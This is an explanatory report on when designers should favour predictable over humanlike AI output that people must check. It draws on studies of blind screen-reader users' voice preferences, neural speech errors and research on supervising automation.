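# Trading naturalness for predictability in AI outputs that humans must supervise

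## What do naturalness and predictability mean when a person must check the output?

Many AI systems produce text, speech or actions that a person has to check before they take effect. For example, a pharmacist approves a dose, an editor approves a translation, and a programmer accepts or rejects a code change. Designers have mostly tried to make such output resemble what a person would say or write. But the person checking it may need to know in advance what the output will look like, where it tends to go wrong, and what the system will do next. One system can often meet both aims, but sometimes somebody has to decide which to give up.

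*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) studies human-like wording in language models, the systems behind chatbots. It compares a plain and a chatty answer to a question about the dosage of Levaquin, a brand of the antibiotic levofloxacin. The plain answer states that the usual dose depends on the type of infection, then gives it. The chatty one opens with "Oh, hey!" and ends by asking whether the user has any other questions. A third version, going a step beyond the plain one, could be a record with the same six fields every time: drug, infection, dose, interval, kidney function and source. A hospital pharmacist might have to approve forty of these records in a shift.

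The kidneys clear levofloxacin from the body, so a patient with poor kidney function may need less of the drug, and an answer that ignores kidney function can do harm. If the record omits it, the pharmacist sees an empty field in a place she already checks. The chat has no such field, so she has to notice the omission herself. She can't look in one fixed place, because the last answer mentioned the kidneys in its first line and the one before that in its last line.

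The example slightly overstates the record's advantages. If the system enters a wrong number in the kidney field, the layout won't expose the error, and a tidy form may make the pharmacist less suspicious. A chatty answer might also include a useful warning that the form has no field for.

Naturalness is how closely an output resembles what a person would say or write, in voice, wording and manner. Predictability is how well a particular person can anticipate what a system will do from what they know about it and the situation. Reliability is how often the system is right. Supervision, or oversight, means watching or reviewing a system's output with the power to correct, reject or stop it, so someone who reads a log the next morning and can't change anything is not supervising.

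A system can be predictable without being reliable. A clock that runs ten minutes fast is never right, but anyone who knows about the error can still use it to tell the time. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) separated the two properties in an experiment where software agents helped participants aim at missiles falling on cities on a screen. The agents came in pairs with matching hit rates, about 70 percent of targets for the better pair and about 30 percent for the worse. Within each pair, one agent scattered its shots at random around the target, while the other's aim also leaned in the same direction every time, for instance above and to the right. A person who notices the lean can correct for it, which isn't possible with random scatter.

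Some engineers define predictability differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one part of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and safety. In that paper, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps, is predictable when its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definition. A low stated confidence gives a supervisor advance warning. But stated confidence is a property of the system, while predictability as defined in this report also depends on the person. A pharmacist can learn to foresee a system's errors even if it states no confidence, and she can miss the errors of a well-calibrated system if she never looks at the figure.

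### Form, errors and action

Predictability covers three things a supervisor might want to know in advance. Predictable form means that the layout, wording and delivery stay the same each time. Predictable errors mean that she can tell where and how the system is likely to be wrong. Predictable action means that she can tell what the system will do next. A design can provide any one without the other two.

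A coding agent might write a status line after every step, always giving the time, file, change and test result in that order. The format is predictable, so the agent's supervisor knows where to find each item, but she can't predict which file the agent will open next or which of its changes will be faulty.

A literature-search agent might search in an unpredictable order and structure every report differently. But if its index stops at a known month, its reader knows in advance that later papers will be missing and can search for them herself.

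A maintenance agent might run the same routine every night: a backup, then the updates, then an email to the administrator. The administrator can predict each action but not its result, because the email is different every time and an update can break in a way he has never seen before.

The distinction matters because designers can easily make form predictable with a template, which may leave the reader feeling that she knows the system better than she does. The pharmacist can learn from the six fields where the dose will appear on the page, but not when it will be wrong.

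### Predictable to whom?

A system's predictability depends on who is predicting it, because an expert can anticipate things that a novice can't. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds 62.5 percent of the time. One does worse as the road gets more winding, and another as the fog thickens. To predict how two others will do, a person has to know both the road and the fog. The failures of the last two follow no simple pattern, and perhaps no pattern at all. A passenger who knows that fog affects the second car can avoid using it on foggy days, but to a passenger who doesn't know this, the car will seem as erratic as the last two.

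The paper accordingly defines a system's unpredictability as the average penalty on forecasts by the best possible forecaster with a fixed set of resources, such as data, time and computing power. The score is therefore relative to forecasters with those resources. The forecaster predicts whether the output will be good, so the definition captures predictable errors but not form. The paper acknowledges that a system that always fails would count as perfectly predictable. Because nobody wants such a system, the goal is the best available trade-off between predictability and good results.

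Training and experience can remove only part of a supervisor's uncertainty about a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little of a system, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system. Someone who fully understands a die still can't predict the next throw. Similarly, a month with a consistent system may turn a novice into an expert, but a system that behaves differently on identical inputs will keep surprising people however long they work with it.

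### Two properties, and where they conflict

Naturalness and predictability are not opposite ends of one scale. Every combination exists.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | A newsreader who presents headlines, reports and weather in the same order every evening | A neural voice (speech software that has learned from recordings) that sounds human and now and then skips a word |
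| **Not natural** | Formant synthesis, speech from rules that model the resonances of the vocal tract: robotic, and the same every time for the same text | Text-recognition software at work on a smudged scan, where any word may come out as nonsense |

The newsreader example shows that people can be predictable without sounding like machines. Still, three features of natural output can make a supervisor's job harder.

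Good writers vary their phrasing, which makes their text harder to check. Suppose a pharmacist has read 39 records in a row that give a dose as "500 mg once daily". If the fortieth says "500 mg twice daily", the difference has a fair chance of standing out. If the earlier records had varied between "one tablet each morning" and "half a gram every 24 hours", the pharmacist would have to work out each time whether the dose had changed or only the wording. Uniform phrasing has a drawback too, because a person who has read 39 identical lines may stop reading them.

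Human cues cause a different problem, because people interpret them as if a person had written them. Cheng and colleagues' examples include the reply "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" to a question about the capital of Malawi. "Maybe" signals doubt when a colleague says it, but it may be a habit of style in a language model's output. If so, a reader who checks the hedged answers and accepts the confident ones is checking the wrong ones. The cue's meaning also varies among people. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design, cites research in which Americans read "maybe" as polite and Koreans read it as evasive. The review also reports that human-like wording raises expectations, so a single failure can cause more anger and lower satisfaction.

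The last difficulty is that imitations can fail inconsistently. A rule-based voice that mispronounces a surname does so every time, so the listener has to learn the error only once. A voice trained by imitation can say the surname correctly nine times and omit it the tenth, which matters to blind people who work with a screen reader. Fluency makes the omission harder to notice, because the sentence may sound just as good without the word.

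### Measuring predictability by asking for forecasts

The obvious way to test whether people can predict a system is to show them some of its behaviour, ask what it will do in new cases, and count how often they are right. Researchers call the result simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people use an explanation of the system's reasoning to forecast its output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, then forecast the output for a changed input. The pharmacist might see the dose for one patient, then forecast what the system would recommend if that patient's kidneys worked half as well. This version seems closer to real supervision, in which the next case resembles the last but isn't identical to it.

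*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the counterfactual version with people. Participants read a yes/no question and the answer given by a "robot", which was actually a language model. They then saw a follow-up question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed the robot's answer and wrote a line explaining their guess. In a second phase they also saw the model's explanation, and the gain in accuracy measured how much it helped. The instructions told them to guess what the robot would answer, regardless of what they believed to be true.

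Without that instruction the test would measure the wrong thing, and even with it, the scores are hard to interpret when the system is reliable. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and a forecaster gives every answer a 95 percent chance of being right. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Her average penalty is 0.0475, close to the ideal of zero, even though she has identified none of the errors. Rabanser and colleagues apply a check to agents' confidence ratings that is more useful to a supervisor. It pairs each success with each failure and counts how often the success received the higher rating. Because her forecasts are all the same, she never rates a success above a failure.

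Some recent studies replace the human forecasters with language models, which cost less and do not tire. But if predictability depends on the observer, a model's success at forecasting does not show that a pharmacist would succeed.

Asking people how predictable a system feels is even easier, but less reliable. In an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, 200 people saw 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled as positive or negative, half of them wrongly. The program added up scores for single words, so it mishandled negation. Participants then forecast its labels for new sentences. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, participants made fewer correct forecasts but rated the program as no less predictable. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and correct forecasts was 0.05, close to zero. However, in a statistical model that also accounted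 for trust and other factors, higher ratings were associated with moderately better forecasts, and higher trust with worse ones.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook it for knowledge of the program. In an earlier test with coloured shapes and arbitrary labels, where nobody could have an opinion of their own, the ratings did follow the real differences in predictability. If they are right, the pharmacist has a particular reason to distrust her feeling that she knows the system, because she may mistake her expertise on drugs for expertise on the software.

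### Shneiderman's objection to the humanlike computer

The dispute over these properties is older than language models. In *Beyond Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (1993) attacked the fashion for "intelligent" machines that talk to their users and argued for predictable, controllable interfaces. He wrote that such interfaces let people form a clear idea of what each action will do, repeat a sequence that worked, recover from errors, and adapt the interface to suit themselves. With intelligent machines, he complained, "users often don't know what the machine is going to do next". He also feared that people who think of a computer as intelligent will feel less responsible when it fails.

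He also criticized the wording of single sentences. In the same year he published *A nonanthropomorphic style guide* (1993), whose subtitle is about curing "the Humpty Dumpty syndrome", his name for language that gives human qualities to technology. Cheng and colleagues attribute three quiz openings to him. The most human is "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions." The least human is "This is a multiple choice exercise," which is also the only one from which a user learns what kind of questions to expect.

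The designers Shneiderman opposed modeled their interfaces on conversation between people. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he describes their ideal as a butler who knows his employer's tastes and acts on a vague request, and points to a 1987 Apple video in which a young man in a bow tie plays the computer. He objected that even occasional surprises make users stop to see what has changed, and make them anxious because they can neither predict the next change nor undo the last.

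Part of his case is now dated. He took the failure of talking cars and vending machines as a sign that speech had little future in offices and homes. His evidence against natural-language queries included a study of only 18 users, who did better with sliders and a map when searching for a house. Conversational systems have since become common. His argument about predictability does not depend on that forecast, and users have more to anticipate when a system does more on its own.

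The best reply to Shneiderman also appealed to prediction. Brenda Laurel's *In Defense of Anthropomorphism* (1992), a talk she gave on a conference panel with him, argued that characters work because people are practised at inferring inner traits from outward ones and predicting behaviour from both. A stranger at a party becomes fairly predictable within minutes, and so does a character in a play. On this view, a humanlike manner gives the user a ready-made theory of the system. But Laurel made this conditional on matching the character's outward traits to its inner ones, which she saw as the art of creating a character. A playwright controls both, but the developer of a language model can give it a careful, modest tone without making it careful, and a user who reasons from the tone will then predict the wrong behaviour.

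## Why do expert screen-reader users choose robotic voices?

Blind computer users have been choosing between natural and predictable speech for decades. They listen to synthetic voices for hours a day, can usually pick from several, and lose time when they pick badly, so their choices deserve some weight. Many of the most experienced users keep a robotic voice, for reasons related to how they use a screen reader and the different ways synthetic speech goes wrong.

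### From screen to speech

A screen reader is a program that presents the contents of a screen as speech or braille. JAWS and NVDA run on Windows, VoiceOver on Apple's devices and TalkBack on Android phones. When someone presses a key to move to the next item, the screen reader looks up the item's name and type and assembles a short text, such as "Send, button". It then passes the text to a speech synthesizer, a separate program that turns it into sound. NV Access, which makes NVDA, explains in *In-Process 17th July 2023* (2023) that the synthesizer alone works out how to make the text sound like speech. NVDA users can change the voice without changing screen readers.

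Much of what a screen-reader user hears is short fragments rather than continuous reading. To find "Print" in a menu, which a sighted user can do at a glance, a blind user presses the down arrow and hears "New", "Open", "Save", "Print", cutting off each word as soon as she recognizes it. A delay of a tenth of a second before each word, which wouldn't matter in an audiobook, would add more than eight minutes a day if she heard 5,000 such fragments, or about 33 hours over a working year of 240 days.

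Most synthesizers begin with the same steps and differ mainly in the later ones. First, they expand numbers and abbreviations, so that "500 mg" becomes "five hundred milligrams". They then use a pronunciation dictionary and spelling rules to turn the words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and give each sound a length and a pitch.

Formant synthesis calculates the sound from a simple model of the voice. When a person speaks, the vocal cords produce a buzz, and the throat and mouth strengthen some of its frequencies. These strengthened frequencies, called formants, distinguish one vowel from another. In a typical man's voice, the two lowest formants lie near 270 and 2,290 hertz for the vowel in "see", and near 730 and 1,090 hertz for the first vowel in "father". The synthesizer generates a buzz, or a hiss for sounds such as "s", and passes it through one filter for each formant.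 It moves from one vowel to the next by sliding the filters to new frequencies.

The synthesizer does little arithmetic, so speech can start almost as soon as the text arrives. In a standard design, a filter uses three multiplications to compute each new point of the sound wave from the incoming buzz and its own last two outputs. Speed and pitch are numbers in the model. To talk twice as fast, the program halves the length of the sounds and calculates a new wave, with no recording to distort. Fixed rules set all these numbers, so the same text at the same settings sounds the same each time. The drawback is that the rules capture only part of what a human voice does, so the speech is clear but plainly artificial.

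Concatenative synthesis joins small units of speech cut from recordings of an actor reading a long script. A common unit is the diphone, which runs from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next. The simplest systems store one copy of each diphone. Larger ones, known as unit selection systems, store many copies and search for the best sequence, penalising units with the wrong pitch or length and neighbours that don't fit together. Because the units come from a person, the result can sound much more natural than formant speech. But the joins may be audible, and to speed up the voice the software has to squeeze recordings made at a normal pace.

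Neural synthesis learns from recordings instead of cutting them up. A neural network trains on text paired with recorded speech, adjusting its internal numbers until it can predict the sound from the text. In one common design, one network produces a spectrogram, a map of how much energy each frequency has at each moment, and a second network turns the map into a sound wave. This takes far more arithmetic than running a handful of filters. Many models also process a whole phrase before they produce any sound, because the right melody for the beginning depends on how the phrase ends.

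Such a network must match each stretch of sound to a word. If it gets this wrong, the voice may skip or repeat a word in the same fluent tone as the rest. Some newer systems also choose each small piece of sound partly at random, much as a language model chooses words, so two readings of the same sentence can differ. Other neural voices have no random step and always read an identical sentence the same way. But changing a neighbouring word may still alter how they pronounce a name, and the listener has no written rule for predicting when that will happen.

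### What daily users told Google

*Text-to-speech for individuals with vision loss* (Podsiadło and Chahar, 2016) gives the fullest account of what blind listeners want from a voice. Both researchers worked at Google, where the TalkBack screen reader was the biggest user of the company's speech synthesizer. In late 2014 and 2015 they recruited 90 daily users of synthetic speech: 50 in England, 20 in the United States and 20 in Spain. Participants were 18 to 81 years old. About 71 percent had no sight, and 41 percent had been blind from birth. They took part in 14 focus groups of six to eight people, and each person also did an hour of individual listening tests. The researchers evaluated 95 candidate voices across the three countries.

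In the focus groups, what people wanted from a voice depended on what they were doing. For what Podsiadło and Chahar call factual use (moving around a device, messaging, or doing a task at work), people wanted efficiency, and they accepted a robotic voice as long as it stayed clear at high speed and responded at once. For leisure, such as reading a book or the news, they wanted a pleasant voice with accurate intonation. Even so, everyone said they used synthetic speech for books only when no recorded audiobook was available.

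People new to screen readers preferred a humanlike voice at close to normal speed, and took time to learn to understand it. Experienced users got used to new voices quickly, cared more about how well a voice worked, and were less sensitive to the odd noises of synthetic speech. According to Podsiadło and Chahar, these users preferred consistently robotic speech to speech "that attempts to sound human-like but sometimes fails".

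Participants also found a half-successful attempt at emotion more disruptive than a neutral reading, even where the text called for emotion. They did not need emotion for factual material. In leisure reading, many still preferred a neutral voice because it let them supply the feeling themselves, as a sighted person does when reading silently.

Participants ranked naturalness well below intelligibility and speed of response, but still called it very desirable when it didn't reduce either. They associated it with less effort, since a voice with natural intonation is easier to follow for a long time. Although they would put up with robotic speech, they disliked voices that sounded harsh, commanding or opinionated. They wanted a voice that sounded helpful and relaxing and didn't add to their stress.

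The listening tests provide limited evidence that experts prefer robotic voices, because nearly all the samples were recordings of professional voice actors, with a few of Google's existing synthetic voices mixed in. Each participant rated between 9 and 14 voices for likeability from 1 to 5, then heard about 50 pairs of voices speaking the same sentence and chose the one they would rather have in a screen reader. The top voices were calm, clear and very consistent, and only two of the top 20 sounded young. Dramatic voices that resembled a radio DJ or a children's storyteller ranked near the bottom. These results show that the listeners liked restraint in a human voice. The claim that experts prefer robotic speech to an imperfect imitation of human speech rests on the focus groups, and Podsiadło and Chahar don't report how many participants expressed this preference.

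Their study also predates neural voices in everyday products. In 2015, a synthetic voice that failed to imitate human speech usually produced a rough join or a misplaced stress, which a listener can hear, rather than silently dropping a word.

### How much does speed explain?

A simpler explanation, which has little to do with predictability, is that expert users may listen very fast and robotic voices distort less when sped up. In its review of earlier work, *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) puts normal speech at 120 to 180 words per minute and experienced screen-reader users' settings at up to 500. It also describes formant synthesis as more resilient to distortion at such speeds.

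The most striking evidence comes from a very small pilot reported in *On the Comprehension of Extremely Fast Synthetic Speech* (Trouvain, 2007). Nine sighted students and two blind ones listened to 28 German texts of about 100 words each. Half the texts used the formant voice in JAWS, and half a more natural diphone voice. The speed rose in seven steps from 3.5 syllables per second, a typical reading pace, to 17.5. For comparison, seven people who said a familiar advertising slogan very fast averaged 10.5. After each text, the students rated how much they had understood, from everything to nothing.

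Trouvain expected the more natural diphone voice to be easier to follow, and it did handle pauses, intonation and unknown words better. But from 8.8 to 14 syllables per second, both groups found it harder to understand than the formant voice. At 17.5, the diphone voice was unintelligible to everyone, while the two blind students could still follow the formant voice without difficulty. Trouvain suggests that the cause is the joins between the diphone voice's recorded segments, which come closer together as speech speeds up.

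The experiment showed by accident that practice helps listeners. The text for one of the formant recordings contained many hyphens, and the voice read each one aloud as "Bindestrich", the German word for hyphen. The sighted students lost track of what was being said, but the blind students, who used that setting every day, had no trouble.

However, the blind students had spent several years with exactly this voice, so the experiment can't separate the advantage of formant synthesis from that of a familiar voice. Trouvain also didn't check what anyone had understood. Both blind students said that the top speed exhausted them after about half an hour, and that they normally listened a little more slowly.

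A larger experiment found less difference between the methods. *On the Intelligibility of Fast Synthesized Speech for Individuals with Early-Onset Blindness* (Stent, Syrdal and Mishra, 2011) tested 36 people with four synthesizers, some formant-based and some built on unit selection, at 300 to 550 words per minute. Participants reported in their own words what they had heard, which is a better measure than a self-rating. Speed significantly affected how much they recalled, while the type of synthesizer produced only a nonsignificant trend. A later analysis of the same data found that the participant's age and familiarity with the voice also mattered.

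Bragg and her colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, with 1,409 online volunteers, of whom 268 had a visual impairment. Volunteers heard single words, yes/no questions such as "Do all animals speak fluent French?", and short sentences to type out. The first six items played at a medium speed. If a volunteer got them all right, apart from small typing slips, the next six played faster. Otherwise they played slower. After three rounds, the program estimated the fastest rate each person could understand.

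The average listening rate was 298 words per minute, well above normal speech. Visually impaired and sighted people averaged nearly the same, at 301 and 297. But visually impaired people under 45 typically did best of any group, and those over 45 typically did worst. Among visually impaired participants, those who had used screen readers for longer tended to understand faster speech, particularly if they were young. This suggests that fast listening is largely learned. But every volunteer heard the same Apple voice, so the results don't show which kind of synthesis is best for fast listening.

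Popular accounts often say that blind listeners can follow 800 or 900 words per minute, faster than any speech in these three experiments. Stent and colleagues went up to 550. Trouvain's top speed would be about 700 in English, assuming one and a half syllables per word, and only two blind people rated it. The higher figures could still be right. *Reading Between the Guidelines* (Branham and Mukkath Roy, 2019), a study of voice assistants, cites research in which blind people could understand up to 25 syllables per second, or about 1,000 words per minute by the same conversion. But a few exceptional listeners don't show what most experts can do, and a screen reader's speed setting is a poor guide to its actual speed. Bragg and colleagues had to time VoiceOver's settings themselves, and found that its pauses between sentences don't shrink in proportion to the words.

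Speed explains some of the preference, but the measured advantage of formant speech is smaller than its reputation suggests. Familiarity may explain more, and it depends on predictability because a listener can only get to know a voice that stays the same.

### Two neural voices in a screen reader

Samuel Proulx, a screen-reader user, tested two neural voices in everyday use with NVDA for *The State of Modern AI Text To Speech Systems for Screen Reader Users* (2026). The voices skipped words, misread numbers, responded with a delay, and gave him less control over the speech than he was used to. This is one person's trial of two voices, and Proulx has an interest in the matter, since he has worked on software that keeps the old commercial synthesizer Eloquence running in new versions of NVDA. But Google's focus groups had cared most about these same faults ten years earlier.

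In the online discussion that followed, Proulx explained why consistency mattered to him even more than accuracy. If a screen reader mispronounces the name "Siobhan", the user can add a respelling such as "shiv-awn" to a pronunciation dictionary. This fixes the problem permanently, but only if the synthesizer treats the respelling the same way everywhere. Proulx wrote that a neural network that converts letters to sounds may say a word correctly in one voice or on one occasion and not on another, so a user cannot reliably fix it. He would accept machine learning elsewhere in the system, but wants pronunciation rules to be "reproducible and modifiable".

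A listener can thus anticipate a predictable error, and she can also correct it once and never have to think about it again. If an error comes and goes, she can't tell whether her correction worked.

Users reject some voices for their delay before judging their accuracy. Proulx said he had not tried the popular neural model Kokoro because it needs about two seconds to generate one second of speech on an ordinary processor. Another participant thought neural voices might work for reading a long document aloud, where the software can prepare the next sentence while speaking the current one, but not for navigating a screen. When someone else proposed generating the speech in advance, Proulx replied that a typical page contains dozens of menus, advertisements and comments he will never listen to, and that much of the content changes constantly.

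The old synthesizers also have problems. One participant said that eSpeak NG, the free synthesizer that comes with NVDA, is tiring because it uses formants only for vowels and recordings for consonants, which makes its "t" and "p" too sharp. Zach Bennoui, who loves Eloquence and trains synthetic voices himself, said it was last updated in 2003 and doubted that blind users could rely on such old software indefinitely. It may stop working after the next system upgrade, and users would then lose its predictable speech.

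Developers are trying to combine the two approaches. A participant in the same discussion said he had spent months on a small neural voice for screen readers that responds instantly and still sounds good. Bennoui described another developer's hybrid, in which a neural network learns from recordings how to set the frequencies of a formant synthesizer. If it works, the voice could gain some naturalness without losing much speed or control. Neither developer had yet published a test with users.

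Some of the practical obstacles have since become smaller. NV Access announced in *NVDA 2026.1* (2026) that its screen reader now supports 64-bit voices that use Microsoft's standard speech interface, which makes it easier for developers to add new voices. But users were still looking for alternatives in July. In a *General TTS Discussion Thread* (2026) on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, Enes Deniz called Eloquence responsive but said that some of its voices sounded odd. He also complained that Apple kept breaking and repairing features such as the pronunciation dictionary. Changes like these affect users even though the synthesizer's own rules may be fixed.

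### Do blind users want robotic assistants too?

A screen reader reads out what is already on the screen, while a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa composes its own replies. Designers of voice assistants have generally modeled those replies on human conversation. Branham and Mukkath Roy examined the public design guidelines of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Alibaba as of September 2018, which totaled 430 pages, 271 of them from Google. All five companies told developers to base dialogue on the way people talk to each other, with everyday language and a distinct personality.

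The guidelines turned this into specific limits. An assistant should say no more than fits in one breath, list no more than three items, and take no more than 20 seconds to read a list out. Google discouraged sounds other than speech as a "mismatch for conversational interfaces", although screen-reader users often navigate by such sounds. Branham and Mukkath Roy point out that these rules assume a sighted listener's memory and speed. In their view, a blind expert who listens at several times the normal rate doesn't need answers that short or that slow. The guidelines discussed children, older people and non-native speakers, but none gave advice on accessibility for disabled users. An earlier poster by the same group, *Beyond being human* (Mukkath Roy, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2019), stated the conclusion in its title.

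The evidence is mixed on whether blind people want an assistant to behave like a screen reader. In *"Nobody Speaks that Fast!"* (2020), Choi and colleagues studied how fast people with vision impairments want a conversational agent to talk. Bragg and colleagues summarize the result as a preference for normal speaking rates. Participants also found the agent's voice more machine-like when it spoke faster. The same person may therefore want a menu read at 400 words per minute and an assistant to speak at 150, perhaps because she takes turns with the assistant, and a fast voice makes the exchange feel less like a conversation.

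*Siri Talks at You* (Abdolrahmani, Kuber and Branham, 2018) reports interviews with 14 legally blind adults, who all relied on screen readers and so had a robotic alternative to compare voice assistants with. They complained that the assistants spoke too slowly, but they preferred the more conversational ones.

In *Speaking with My Screen Reader*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked what a conversational screen reader should be like. Nobody had built one, so they wrote short audio plays in which fictional users talk to an assistant. The assistant appeared as a joking Friend, a formal Butler, a serious Expert and a mindful Caregiver. Fourteen blind and low-vision people listened, and most thought conversation would improve on their current screen readers. Six liked the Butler best and five the Caregiver, while eight liked the Friend least, calling it "bossy" and "overbearing".

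This preference is awkward for Shneiderman, who had used the butler to describe the sort of interface he opposed. But the Butler is also more restrained than the Friend, and listeners in Google's tests likewise preferred the calm voices. Each role appeared in a different situation, such as ordering food on a bus or train, or monitoring health outdoors, so participants may have been reacting partly to the situation. They also listened to a two-minute play rather than using the Butler themselves, so they didn't have to find out what it does when it misunderstands.

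The participants wanted to keep some control. They wanted to move the cursor themselves and know exactly where it was, decide how the assistant summarized a screen, and delegate whole tasks when it suited them. For some private tasks, they preferred the impersonal screen reader. They also hoped the assistant would adapt to their habits and moods, but expected to set its speed, voice and level of detail by hand. These wishes conflict because an adaptive assistant changes without the user asking.

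*VoxVista* (Prakash, Kolgar Nayak and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for expressive speech. It describes a system that reads online discussions aloud, with a different natural voice for each commenter and a tone that a language model selects for each comment. In initial interviews with 14 experienced blind users, 12 said that monotonous narration made it harder to pick out the important parts of a discussion. Five said they added emotion in their heads and found it tiring, whereas Google's participants had described much the same practice as a pleasure. The material may explain the difference. A novel usually has one narrator, but a comment thread has many contributors, and a single voice doesn't help the listener tell them apart.

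Twenty other blind participants then used VoxVista and two single voices, one labelled robotic and one natural, on threads from Reddit, Amazon, X and Canvas, a teaching platform. They rated VoxVista clearly highest overall, followed by the natural voice and then the robotic one. All of them said VoxVista helped them tell comments apart. But the natural voice scored slightly higher than VoxVista for understanding the context, and a quarter of the participants were undecided because they also valued the consistency of one voice.

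The experiment provides only limited evidence about experts' habits. The researchers fixed the speech at 140 words per minute, a speed at which natural voices are at their best and robotic ones have no advantage. The voice labelled robotic came from Windows OneCore, whose voices NV Access describes as relatively natural, so the participants never heard Eloquence or eSpeak NG. The researchers also didn't test whether participants noticed misreadings. VoxVista interprets each comment before reading it, so its delivery depends more on interpretation than an ordinary voice's does. If it reads a sarcastic remark as sincere, it misleads the listener while sounding confident.

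### From listening to supervising

Some screen-reader users now supervise AI systems at work. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, studied 16 programmers, 13 of them totally blind, who used GitHub Copilot. Copilot can complete a line of code, answer questions or, in its agent mode, plan a task, edit files and run commands by itself. The programmers had a tutorial and a set task, then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks and kept a diary.

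They favoured the more advanced features and did not ask for less automation. Those features also helped with work that had been hard to do without sight, such as designing a visual interface. But as they moved from writing code to supervising it, they had trouble reviewing Copilot's output and tracking what it was doing and what came next. They also stressed the need to stay in control. A sighted programmer can see the chat, the code and the test results together, but a screen-reader user hears only one at a time, and a change in another window makes no sound unless someone has designed one. Copilot's "accessible view" shows its replies as plain text, which solves the formatting problem for the replies but not for the files it has changed.

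The experts' own habits suggest that a steady voice helps with checking because they can learn which mistakes it makes. Suppose one of them is proofreading an email in which she has typed "form" instead of "from". A rule-based voice says "form", and she hears her mistake. The voice can also make mistakes of its own. In the Library Company's *Dear Readers*, a series of essays on listening to texts, a blind writer describes a default voice called Reed, which pronounces "read" in the past tense when it should be in the present. Someone who knows this quirk can tell that the error is in the voice, ignore it, and correct only the text. With a voice that sometimes drops words, a missing "not" could be an error in the voice or the text, and she has to go back through the sentence to find out which.

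A constant voice also lets designers use a change of voice to convey information. Das, Piper and Gergle (2022) did this in collaborative writing software. After interviewing 20 academics and professionals with vision impairments, they marked comments and suggested edits with short sounds, background tones and different synthetic voices. A listener can hear that a colleague has altered a passage without waiting for the screen reader to announce it. If the voice already varied from sentence to sentence to sound lively, listeners would miss the signal much more easily.

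These advantages don't extend to the accuracy of the text. If a language model writes the wrong dose, Eloquence will read it as clearly as the right one. Experts can tell errors in the speech from errors in the text, but this skill helps them catch errors in the text only by letting them rule out errors in the speech. The pharmacist's six-field record has the same limit.

These studies don't establish whether steady speech helps people catch more mistakes. Most of them measured which voices people liked or how much they understood, not whether they found errors. Chen and colleagues cite research on tools that describe scenes to blind users, in which people's satisfaction and trust did not always match the accuracy of the descriptions. In a direct test, experienced users would proofread documents containing planted mistakes, with a formant voice and with a neural one. Researchers would count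 the mistakes they found, the ones they missed, and the correct passages they wrongly flagged. Participants would need to listen at their own speed and to have spent as long with the neural voice as with the formant one. Such participants may be hard to find.

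## Does predictable behaviour make people better supervisors of automation?

Unlike most studies of synthetic speech, research on automation has long measured whether people catch errors, because pilots and plant operators have to watch machines that are nearly always right. This research favours predictable machines because supervisors can correct errors they know about, and can notice faults more easily when everything else stays the same. It also provides the best evidence against predictability, from experiments in which people stopped checking a machine that performed at a constant level.

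### Correcting a known error and spotting a new one

Suppose an automatic sight helps someone aim along a horizontal line. On average it points 30 pixels to the right of the target, and individual shots scatter around that point with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 pixels. Engineers often summarise such errors with the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared miss. For an average error *b* and a standard deviation *s*, this equals √(*b*² + *s*²), which here is √(900 + 100), or 31.6 pixels. A sight with an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 31.6 pixels has the same root mean square error.

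The two sights are no longer equal once a person is involved. Someone who has learned one sight's lean can aim 30 pixels to the left of where it points, which reduces her error from 31.6 pixels to 10. Studying the other sight won't help her, because its next miss is as likely to go left as right.

She needs little practice to learn the lean. If she shifts her aim to correct for a single miss, the error on later shots falls to 14.1 pixels. If she averages four misses first, it falls to 11.2. But if she corrects for the random sight's last miss, she adds one random error to another, and the error grows to 44.7 pixels. A supervisor who corrects for a pattern she sees in random errors can therefore do worse than one who makes no correction.

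Regular behaviour also helps supervisors catch faults that nobody has seen before. Suppose a maintenance agent's nightly backup takes 20 minutes on average, and a certain fault adds two minutes. The administrator investigates any backup that runs past a limit, which he sets so that 5 percent of normal backups exceed it. If normal times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes, the limit is 23.3 minutes, and he catches the fault on about 26 percent of the nights it occurs. If the standard deviation is one minute, he can lower the limit to 21.6 minutes, and he catches the fault on about 64 percent of those nights.

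If the fault occurs one night in a hundred, only about one alarm in nine is real, even with the more regular backup. After repeated false alarms, the administrator may stop investigating.

The gain also depends on whether the fault changes what he watches. If the agent backs up the wrong folder but takes the usual 20 minutes, he will investigate on 5 percent of those nights, the same as by chance, however regular the backups are.

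A crash at Detroit in August 1987 involved a cue of this kind. Prinzel (2002) recounts in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that a Northwest Airlines jet took off without its flaps and slats extended. The crew had not used the taxi checklist, and the system that should have warned them was not working. They heard no warning, just as they would have heard none if the wings had been set correctly. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board.

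### An aiming game with five helpers

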